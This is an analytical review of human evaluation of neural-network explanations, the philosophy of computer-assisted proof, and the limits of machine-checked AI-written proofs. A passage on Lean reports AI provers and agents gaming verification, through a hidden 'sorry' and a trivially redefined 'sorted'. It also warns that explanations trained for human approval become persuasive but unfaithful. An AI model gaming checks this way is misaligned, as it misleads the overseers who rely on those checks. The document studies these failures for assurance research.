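- In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task. For example, safety reviewers might look for flaws in an agent that a company is about to release, some with an explanation of its network and some without.
- In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, so researchers can recruit members of the public. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a network's output (forward simulation), or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output (counterfactual simulation).
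- In functionally grounded evaluation, nobody takes part. Researchers use a formal measure, such as the number of terms in a model, as a proxy for how good the explanation is.

Proxies are easier to use than experiments with people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly where such experiments have already shown that the proxies work. For real tasks, they also suggest comparing an explanation's benefit with that of one written by a person, which is a demanding baseline.

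*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) surveyed research on language processing and found that explanations were rarely evaluated on real tasks. Since then, researchers have started to replace human participants with AI systems. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes studies that use language models in place of people and warns that the models can bypass the explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores interpretability tools by how much they help an AI system predict a model's behaviour. Good results from either method do not show that a person would benefit.

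### Experiments with language models

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, tested whether people can use descriptions of a language model's features. They gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 features from GPT-2. For each description, a participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the similar phrase, so participants did well only if they knew where the feature stops responding.

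Some descriptions were in ordinary English and others in a structured notation. The notation for a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m." is [:field time:][:symbol p.m.:], where "field" means anything of the named kind and "symbol" means the exact text. Participants did at least as well with the notation as with English on 9 of the 12 features. Everyone who read the notation for this feature included "p.m." in their phrases, whereas one person who read the English description took it to mean any time in the evening. But the notation for days of the week led many people to write just "Monday", which barely activated the feature because it responds to days within full sentences.

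So an explanation in a form closer to code can be easier for people to use than one in prose. The experiment doesn't show how much either format helps, because it had no group without descriptions. Boggust and colleagues also chose features that both formats described accurately, but a reviewer could not assume that descriptions were accurate.

The evidence is weaker for circuit graphs, which trace how features influence an output. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) showed 18 computer science undergraduates such graphs and two other analyses, with explanations written by an AI model. Students who were new to language models answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, and the most experienced answered all of them correctly. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that the explanations helped beginners catch up,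 but the questions may have been easy, and the scores don't show how the students would have done without the explanations. Other studies mainly examine whether people find a tool usable, as *ConceptViz* (2025) did with 12 students who explored a model's features.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, ran a randomised comparison with 61 people who had no formal background in AI. The PatchLens tool shows the words closest to a model's activations at each layer and lets users copy an activation from one run into another. Copying the right one from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into a sentence about the Colosseum makes the model place the Colosseum in Paris. The comparison group used Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that shows the parts of a language model and how they fit together.

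Afterwards, the PatchLens group answered an average of 7.4 of 13 questions correctly, and the other group averaged 8.7. The difference could be due to chance. The questions covered general facts, such as how a model generates text one token at a time, so they did not test whether looking inside a model helps people predict what it will do.

An earlier workshop by the same team suggests that readable activations can show things a model's output does not. A philosophy student gave a model the pairs "man: woman", "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, possibly a trace of a stereotype, but the final output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". However, the student was unsure how to draw conclusions about the model's general behaviour from this.

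### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like an explanation that anyone can read. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences influence later ones. They took reasoning about simple maths problems from two models, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty graduates then answered 50 questions, choosing the influential sentence from four candidates in each.

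Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time. In one problem, James runs several 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader might choose the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but the model could still find that number in the problem itself.

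This result shows that people can find a text easy to read and still misjudge how the model uses it. It doesn't show that they would be equally bad at predicting the model's answers, because deleting a remark such as "let me break this down" may change what the model writes next without changing its conclusion.

### Earlier experiments

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped people predict a network's outputs, and ruled out several easy ways to score well. Thirty-two trained undergraduates made predictions before and after seeing explanations of two small networks, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and another that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In forward simulation, the test examples differed from the explained ones, because many explanations give away the output. The networks were wrong on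 half of the test examples, so participants couldn't score well by giving the true answer.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns group the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights for the most important inputs) | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
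| Anchor (a rule that usually gives the same output) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (a similar known example) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary (small edits that change the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant, those for LIME on income records and for Prototype in counterfactual simulation. About one in 20 would be significant by chance if no explanation had any effect. But 16 of the changes were positive, and the margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

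An accurate explanation can be useless for prediction. In one case, a network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the Anchor explanation was that the review contained "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the rating of an edited review that began "A teary film". The explanation did not help them because it covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet".

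In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) recruited more than 1,900 people online to study 767 units in nine vision networks. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse with synthetic images generated to activate the unit. Borowski and colleagues had already found the same difference between photographs and synthetic images for one network in 2021.

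The larger networks were no easier to read. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest network in the comparison. But the largest had only 89 million weights, so the result is weak evidence about today's biggest models.

The 80% accuracy also depended on extreme test pictures. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme pictures, accuracy fell sharply, and almost to chance with synthetic examples. People had learned what a unit responds to most strongly, but much less about how it responds to ordinary pictures.

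### Feeling that one understands

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write down how the devices work, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

Readable explanations can also mislead people who study networks. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, a language model from Google. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often seemed to share a clear theme, but when the researchers drew sentences from a different collection of text, the same neuron seemed to have a different theme. Each theme looked convincing to someone who had seen only one collection.

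People's ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for testing whether the explanations help them predict a network's output. Hase and Bansal asked participants how well each explanation showed why the network gave its output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On the film reviews, an increase from 4 to 5 on their seven-point scale went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve predictions.

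People's ratings of their own knowledge may be more informative. In both groups that Lincroft and colleagues studied, people who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher. But the two groups' average ratings were almost the same (3.45 out of 5 with PatchLens and 3.30 with the other tool), even though the PatchLens group answered 57% of the questions correctly and the other group 67%.

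These findings matter because researchers often let people choose the explanation they like best. *CafGa* (2025), for example, asked participants to pick the most helpful of three explanations. If developers train an AI system to write explanations that people approve of, it will learn to write persuasive ones. These may not be faithful, because readers who cannot see the network can reward only what sounds right to them. Developers could avoid part of this problem by rewarding explanations that help readers correctly predict the network's behavior on new inputs, since a persuasive but false explanation would usually lead to bad predictions.

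### Would trained researchers do better?

Defenders of human comprehension can reply that hour-long tests of students and online volunteers reveal little about researchers who spend months on one network. People needed to know trigonometry to work out how the modular addition network operates, and four chess grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves by studying its choices. A test of average accuracy may also miss the main benefit, because a safety reviewer might need to notice only one dangerous mechanism.

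The reply is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Researchers publish the cases that worked, usually without comparing them to a similar team that had no explanation. In the test by Levy and colleagues, participants with experience of AI did no better than the others, though they were not specialists in interpretability. Lincroft and colleagues also cite research in which machine learning practitioners trusted interpretability tools too much and used them for purposes the methods don't support. There is some more encouraging evidence. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports that its new type of model kept its advantage in a prediction task among 13 people who rated themselves advanced or expert. But these models add up separate effects and are much simpler than a large network, and the order of the tasks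 may have influenced the result.

A better test would give professional auditors several days to find a flaw that researchers had planted in a network. All the auditors could run the network and use ordinary testing tools. Some would also get faithful, readable explanations of its internals, others would get equally fluent but false ones, and the rest would get none. If faithful explanations helped, the auditors who had them would find the flaw more often than those with only the testing tools. Results from the group with false explanations would show how much a convincing but false text can raise auditors' confidence or lead them away from the flaw.

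The experiment would be expensive because it needs many auditors. If 20% of auditors would find the flaw with ordinary tools and 40% would find it when also given faithful explanations, researchers would need about 80 auditors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer might be enough if each auditor examined several networks. The experiment should also include some flaws that arose in ordinary training, because planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* raises this concern about similar tests with AI auditors.

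If the explanations made no difference even then, companies and regulators would have much less reason to rely on a human reader to catch dangers nobody had specified.

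## How mathematicians came to accept proofs no one can survey

Mathematicians have argued about relying on programs instead of human readers since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a proof nobody could check without a computer. Most mathematicians now accept such proofs, partly because computers now check them differently.

### Four colours and some 1,500 cases

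The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map, with every country in one piece, so that countries with a common border have different colours. Countries that meet only at a point may share a colour. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that stood for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Appel and Haken describe their method as an extension of the valid parts of Kempe's.

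Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. If it has a country with only three neighbours, merging that country with one of them gives a smaller map, so four colours are enough. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it, so the original map needed only four. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore cannot contain a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if they can rule it out in this way, sometimes after swapping colours elsewhere on the map.

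Mathematicians call a set of arrangements unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible arrangements proves the theorem. If some map needed five colours, the smallest such map would have to contain an arrangement from the set, but it cannot contain a reducible one. Kempe showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours, but his argument that a country with exactly five neighbours is reducible was flawed.

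Appel and Haken needed larger arrangements to replace that case, and they found them with a method that Heinrich Heesch had developed. The method gives each country a number, called its charge, equal to 6 minus its number of neighbours. On the maps that matter for the proof, the charges always add up to 12. Moving charge between countries leaves the total unchanged, so at least one country must still have a positive charge afterwards. The mathematician then lists every arrangement that could leave a country with a positive charge, and this list is an unavoidable set.

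The historian Robin Wilson gives a simple example for maps on which every country has at least five neighbours. Each country with five neighbours gives a fifth of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more. A country can then end up positive only if the map contains two adjacent countries with five neighbours each, or a country with five neighbours next to one with six.

Proving that an arrangement is reducible can take much longer. One arrangement of four countries has a ring of six others around it, and there are 31 essentially different ways to colour the ring. Sixteen of these extend directly to the four countries inside, and the other 15 do so after some colour swaps. A patient person can check these, but each extra country in the ring roughly triples the number of colourings. A ring of 14, the largest size in the final proof, has 199,291.

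Appel and Haken give the number of arrangements as about 1,500, while Yu and Jia (2025) give it as 1,936 in *Truth Without Comprehension*. The computer took more than 1,200 hours, according to daviddarling.info's *four color problem*.

Appel recalled that an early talk about the proof split the audience by age. People over 40 could not believe a proof by computer was correct, and people under 40 could not believe a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was. The part done by hand did contain an error, which a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found in the 1980s and Appel and Haken then corrected.

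### An experiment inside a proof

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer had changed what a mathematical proof is. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. A traditional proof is convincing, surveyable and formalizable. It is surveyable if a person can take it in and check it as a whole, and formalizable if someone could write it out in a formal logic.
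2. The proof of the four-colour theorem is convincing and formalizable. It is not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's part in a lifetime.
3. People trust that part because of what experience has taught them about computers and programs.
4. The proof therefore contains an experiment, and people know the theorem partly from experience rather than by reasoning alone.

Tymoczko concluded that people must revise four common beliefs about mathematics: that they know all its theorems by reasoning alone, that it has no empirical content, that it relies on proofs and never on experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than any in natural science.

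Secco and Pereira object that he uses "survey" for several different things, including seeing a proof at a glance and checking it line by line. They prefer a distinction from Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check every step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps are enough. The four-colour proof is not locally surveyable, but it is globally surveyable, since anyone who understands unavoidable sets and reducibility can see why the computer's results would settle the question.

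The demand for surveyability comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* he wrote, "Only a structure whose reproduction is an easy task is called a 'proof'." For him, people must be able to tell for certain whether a copy of a proof is the same proof. If someone added two seven-digit numbers by drawing millions of strokes, nobody could tell by looking whether a second copy matched the first. Enayat (2026) stresses in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that Wittgenstein did not require a proof to be short or easy.

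By this standard the four-colour proof might even count as surveyable. Appel pointed out in 1984 that a doubtful reader could write a new program, enter the same inputs and rerun the check. Stuart Shanker, drawing on Wittgenstein, argued the opposite in 1987. He held that a proof must let people see how its steps are connected, and that Appel and Haken had only described what a computer did. In his view they had solved the problem empirically without proving a theorem. Secco and Pereira reply that a description of the computer's operations also serves as a set of rules that a person with enough time could follow by hand.

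### Which replies hold up

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that a reader cannot follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is a computer's proof that nobody can follow. This argument defeats the claim that the word "proof" needs a new meaning, but it does not explain what entitles people to believe that the computer has found a proof, which is the harder part of Tymoczko's challenge. Swart (1980) also wanted to count all mathematical truths as a priori, however people reach them, but he proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem.

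Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that computer proofs rest partly on experience but denied that this was new. Someone who calculates by hand also has to believe that they made no mistakes and read their own symbols correctly. Their reply seems the strongest of these, because the reliability of whoever or whatever does the calculation has always mattered. Kempe used no computer, and his colleagues still needed 11 years to find his mistake.

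Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that relying on a computer resembles relying on another person's testimony. A mathematician who learns of a theorem from a colleague has to hear the words, but Burge thought that hearing them is not part of the justification for believing the theorem. Knowledge gained from a colleague or a computer could therefore still be a priori. This conclusion depends on a disputed theory of testimony, but the comparison is useful without it. Mathematicians who use the classification of finite simple groups also take most of the proof on trust. Unlike Appel and Haken's computer, however, a colleague can answer questions about the argument.

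Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem partly from experience. He added that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. Tymoczko's claim about experience therefore holds, although it also applies to long proofs done by hand. His suggestion that the theorem is less certain than other mathematics does not follow from it.

### Proof as a social process

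Also in 1979, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked the idea of proving programs correct. They argued that a proof is a message, and that people come to believe a theorem through what they do with the message. A mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, who may lose interest or spot a mistake. Referees read the written version. Other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own work. Carl Friedrich Gauss found at least six proofs of one theorem about prime numbers, and by 1979 there were more than 50.

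They also describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. Exchanging proofs did not settle the matter, because neither group could find an error in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

A verification, meaning a formal proof that a program meets its specification, goes through no such process. De Millo and colleagues imagine a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification. Nobody would read it for pleasure, explain it to a friend or borrow a technique from it. Changing one line of the program might make the whole verification useless. They predicted that if anyone built an automatic verifier and gave it a real program, it would never return the message "VERIFIED."

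The verified compiler and operating-system core that Gross and colleagues mention show that this prediction was wrong. Richard Lipton (2019) reported in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for a book of classics in computer science, a colleague complained of "polemical overreach". The argument's main flaw is its assumption that people must read a verification to have good reason to believe it. The social process can apply to the checker instead. Many people use the same checker, read its code, report its errors and write rival checkers, so confidence in it can grow much as confidence in a theorem does.

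Another of their objections has held up better. People's requirements for a program are informal and its specification is formal, so no formal proof can close the specification gap between the two. They mention the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 rates of pay. A program could follow its specification perfectly and still underpay a driver if somebody had left that driver's rate out of the specification.

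DeMillo and Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (November 2026) extended the argument to proofs written by AI, after OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts. They argue that an AI system may formalise the wrong statement, that the checker is software people must trust, and that nobody can learn a technique from a proof they cannot read. They add that AI systems can now produce proofs at almost no cost, while mathematicians have limited time to read them. They challenge the developers to submit one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can defend it.

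DeMillo and Lipton put the value of a manuscript that teaches nobody anything at "effectively zero". This is too strong even for mathematics, because other mathematicians could use the theorem as a step in their own proofs. The 1979 paper itself lists such use among the ways a theorem gains credibility. The claim is even less true for safety, since an engineer who needs to know that an insulin pump never exceeds a certain dose can use a correct proof without learning anything from it.

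### Moving the trust to a small program

In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found a simpler proof of the four-colour theorem, with 633 arrangements. It still needed a computer, and readers still had to trust programs written specially for it. Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

Georges Gonthier removed most of that burden in 2005. Working with Benjamin Werner, he wrote out the whole proof, including the parts people had checked by hand, in Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Gonthier also wrote a program in Coq to test whether arrangements are reducible, and proved that any arrangement it reports as reducible is in fact reducible. Readers could then rely on Coq instead of studying his program.

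The kernel is the part of a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. In the simplest designs, it accepts a statement only if the statement is an axiom or follows from accepted statements by one of a few fixed rules. For example, it can infer B from A and "if A then B". The software that searches for the proof may be huge and full of errors, because the kernel rejects any step that breaks the rules. People still need to trust the kernel, the machine that runs it, the axioms and the statement of the theorem.

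Thomas Hales turned to formal proof because referees could not fully check his proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more space than the usual pyramid of stacked oranges, which fills about 74%. Hales announced his proof in 1998. It combined about 300 pages of text with large computer calculations. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the text in 2005.

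By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, which he and a large team completed in 2014. According to Yu and Jia, the proof has about half a million lines written for the proof assistant HOL Light, which expand to hundreds of millions of elementary steps. At 1,000 steps an hour, a person would need a century of full-time work to read 200 million of them. The kernel of HOL Light has fewer than 500 lines, so a programmer can read all of it.

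A small kernel can still be wrong. Yu and Jia mention an error in Coq's kernel in the early 2010s that briefly allowed it to accept false theorems, and note that compilers and processors can also have faults. Tymoczko's point about experience therefore also applies to formal proofs. But thousands of proofs use the same kernel, so people have many chances to notice an error and can recheck old proofs after fixing it.

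### Wanting to know why

William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the dispute over Appel and Haken's proof arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He believed mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, and had seen in his own career that theorems alone might not do this. As a young man he proved a series of major results about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon left the subject, partly because his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from and partly because they thought he was leaving little to prove.

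Formal proof can aid understanding. Gonthier said that writing a formal proof forces people to understand why the proof works, and he developed some new mathematics in the process. But this benefit goes to whoever writes the proof. If an AI system writes it and a kernel checks it, people may learn only that the theorem is true.

### Networks without a theorem

People who want assurance about neural networks can rely on a small checker, as mathematicians have. Wu and colleagues' verifier already resembles a kernel, since nobody has to trust the explanations it receives. Bassler's distinction also applies, because an official could understand why a proof's strategy is enough to establish a property, as mathematicians do with the four-colour theorem, and leave the individual steps to a program.

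Neural networks are a harder case because they come with no theorem to prove. Nobody has stated what it would mean for a language model to be safe as exactly as mathematicians stated the four-color and Kepler conjectures. Guthrie's 1852 question was simple enough for a child to understand, and for the next 124 years everyone who worked on it knew what a proof would have to show. Hales's referees knew exactly what he claimed about packing balls, even though they couldn't check all of his calculations.

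Even an exact statement may turn out to be false. Mathematicians had some reason to expect a proof of the four-colour theorem, because they had tried for over a century to draw a map that needed five colours and failed. There may be no similar reason to expect a statement about a network to be true, since the network has whatever properties its training happened to produce. The four-colour theorem also covers any new map someone draws, while a proof about one set of weights may not apply to the next.

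## What AI-written proofs show about the limits of a machine check

In 2026, AI systems solved several open problems in mathematics with proofs that a program could check. These proofs tested how far people can rely on a check when nobody has understood the proof. People stated the four-colour theorem long before anyone proved it, but an AI system wrote many of the new formal statements as well as the proofs. The proofs have held up well so far. Most of the difficulties concern what the checked statements mean and how little people have learned from the proofs.

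### What Lean verifies and what it cannot

The proofs are in Lean, a proof assistant like Coq and HOL Light. Its users usually take definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. Lean checks each proof with a small kernel and can also list the axioms the proof uses. A proof should normally use no axioms beyond three standard ones.

Lean cannot check that a formal statement means what people intended. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that if n is greater than 2, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The natural numbers in this statement are meant to start at 1, but Lean's start at 0. An AI system that translated the theorem word for word could disprove the formal version, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

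Such specification gaps are common. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) used programs to check about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five test sets for AI provers. The programs produced 4,833 findings. Many were warnings, for example about Lean's conventions that 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and that 2 divided by 0 is 0. But in 398 cases a program could certify a fault, such as a false theorem or assumptions that could never all be true. One problem about repeating patterns required that no number smaller than the period was also a period. Under the formal definition, 0 is a period of every pattern, so no pattern met the requirement. Any conclusion follows from assumptions that cannot all be true, so an AI prover could solve the problem trivially.

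Programs can therefore catch some faulty statements, but a statement that is true and provable may still pass every automatic test when it differs from the intended one. This happened even in Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026, *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*). The proof shows that balls packed inside a sphere of radius r have a density of at most π/√18 + c/r. In 2017, three years after the team finished, a reader named Scharf pointed out that the proven statement lets c depend on the packing, whereas the intended one has a single c for all packings. The Kepler conjecture follows either way, because c/r shrinks to zero as r grows, but the kernel could not have detected the difference.

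### Proofs that passed without proving the claim

Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean then assumes the result and normally prints a warning. People who test AI provers usually check that the code compiles and does not contain the word "sorry".

Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found that this is not enough. They tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small AI prover, on problems from a university mathematics competition. With 128 attempts per problem and a search through possible proof plans, the prover produced 44 proofs that passed the usual check. Bodla and Yang then listed the axioms behind each proof and found that 19 relied on the hidden form of "sorry". Sampling whole proofs with the same number of attempts produced 8 such proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace earlier cases from the same family of models to a bug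 in one of Lean's search commands, which could report success without a kernel-checked proof. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

A stricter machine check caught these false proofs, so they don't show that human readers are needed. Another failure is harder to catch automatically. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues of a swarm of AI agents doing research. In that study, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed without a real proof because of a shortcut in a definition. Suppose an agent has to prove that a program sorts any list, and may write the definition of "sorted" itself. If it defines every list as sorted, the proof takes one line. The shortcut changes what the theorem means and not how the agent proves it, so the list of axioms looks normal, and someone has to read the definition to find the problem.

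### Three layers of verification

Kallel and El Louadi separate three questions that people run together when they say that someone has verified a proof:

- **Valid derivation:** does the conclusion follow from the assumptions and definitions? A program can answer this at almost no cost.
- **Faithful statement:** do the formal statement and its definitions mean what people meant by the informal question? This takes an expert who knows both the subject and the formal language.
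- **Significance:** is the result new, and does it matter? A research community decides this over time.

Before proof assistants, a referee who worked through a proof line by line would usually notice if the theorem meant something odd, because following the argument required understanding the objects in it. A machine check removes the need for this reading, so the statement needs a separate review, which people can easily forget to do. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems explicitly separates the two tasks. A program checks the solutions, but new problems must pass a careful review before they are added.

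### Ten results and one disputed conjecture

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to ten problems that had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. Each came with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi praise the release for having no unproved steps, using only the three standard axioms and supporting a second, independent kernel.

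OpenAI also put the statements in separate files, so that people could read them without the proofs. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, about 380 times as much as the statements, which take up 55.6 kilobytes. But the statement files contain 218 definitions written for the project, whereas many people would already have read definitions taken from Mathlib. The project's records list its review status as "agent-reviewed". This suggests that an AI system compared the statements with the intended claims, although a person may have done so too.

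One result was a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about whether certain infinite groups can differ when the algebras built from them are the same. Within a day, a critique claimed that the groups in OpenAI's construction lacked a property that the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and other readers found an apparent error in the critique, which seemed to be machine-written. Some people asked language models which side was right. The dispute was still open after four weeks, which Kallel and El Louadi blame on the lack of a specialist willing to read the 223 lines of the statement file and judge what they mean.

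The dispute may show less than they think. By their own account, the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If the other definitions in the file are also right, Lean's check already establishes that a counterexample exists, and the critique could at most show that the written paper describes it badly. The machine check left only 22 definitions to verify, but somebody still had to read them.

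The result looked safer by 10 September. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed serious error in any main theorem. Sienicki and Sienicki wrote some of the assessments themselves, and many covered only part of a proof. One reviewer still wanted a major revision of the eighth result because the written argument was too compressed to check. A mathematician named Zhou, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had also independently found two groups that refute Connes's conjecture. OpenAI's stronger claim, that there are infinitely many such groups, still depends on OpenAI's own proof.

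Human review can also fail. An early report of an error in the sixth result was wrong because software had dropped a bar over a symbol when extracting the text from a PDF. The bar meant "not", so the reviewer read the probability of failure as the probability of success.

### Navier–Stokes and the proof that people read

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and that the Lean version took another 17 hours. The proof covers versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid. Most people who mention the problem mean the versions without one, so even a perfect proof leaves open the question many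 of them had in mind.

The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem, for which it offers a million-dollar prize, "has apparently been settled". By the end of the month, independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page paper or checking that the Lean statement matches the paper's claim.

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof differs from the paper it is supposed to formalise. The paper controls the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean version needs m + 5 and so proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They object that the check does not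 verify the argument people will read.

They show how this can happen with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write this proof in Lean. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. Lean accepted the chatbot's version, but the original proof was wrong.

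Similarly, a company might publish a readable explanation of its neural network together with a formal proof that the network has some property. Even if the proof is valid and its statement is faithful, the explanation may describe a different mechanism. A reviewer who wants to rely on the explanation would need to test its faithfulness separately.

### Correct proofs that teach little

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes mathematicians who believe the Navier–Stokes proof is correct but have struggled to learn from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

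Klowden and Tao had warned in March about "odorless" proofs. Experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by what Klowden and Tao call its smell, which includes whether it explains why the result holds and which steps are difficult. Training an AI system only to produce formally correct proofs does not reward it for supplying this. *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) illustrates the difference with the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. Adding them one by one verifies that the total is 5,050. Writing the list again in reverse underneath also shows why, because each of the 100 columns adds up to 101 and the total is half of 10,100.

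People can sometimes recover the insight afterwards. In *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular*, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) gave the AI system AxiomProver a new claim about prime numbers in ordinary mathematical language. AxiomProver wrote both the Lean statement and the proof. The proof was about 3,500 lines long, and more than 1,000 of those lines established a classical fact that a mathematician would simply cite. The team then worked out the ideas behind the code and wrote a readable proof. This work takes time from people who know the subject, and in this case they already knew the methods used.

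The specialist time needed to check formal statements is now scarce. In September, OpenAI said that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 further problems, and in October it released 722 manuscripts. If each manuscript came with a formal statement that a specialist could check in three days, checking them all would take one specialist about nine working years, and no single specialist knows all the fields involved. DeMillo and Lipton's complaint about readers' time therefore applies even if one cares only whether the theorems are true.

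### What this means for networks

Kallel and El Louadi extend their argument to software specifications. Statements about neural networks can also have a specification gap, but its size varies greatly.

"Accuracy on these inputs is at least 90 per cent" is easy to state formally. If S is a finite set of inputs, f(x) is the network's answer to x and y(x) is the right answer, the claim is

|{x ∈ S : f(x) = y(x)}| ≥ 0.9 |S|,

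where the vertical bars mean the number of members in a set. Proofs of this kind already exist for small networks. A person still has to look at the statement. If an error in loading the data left S empty, the claim would be true of every network, because 0 ≥ 0. The answers in y might be wrong, or the inputs might be unlike those the network will meet in use, in which case the result would be valid and faithful but would matter little. But a competent engineer can understand the statement in a minute and list most of what could be wrong with it.

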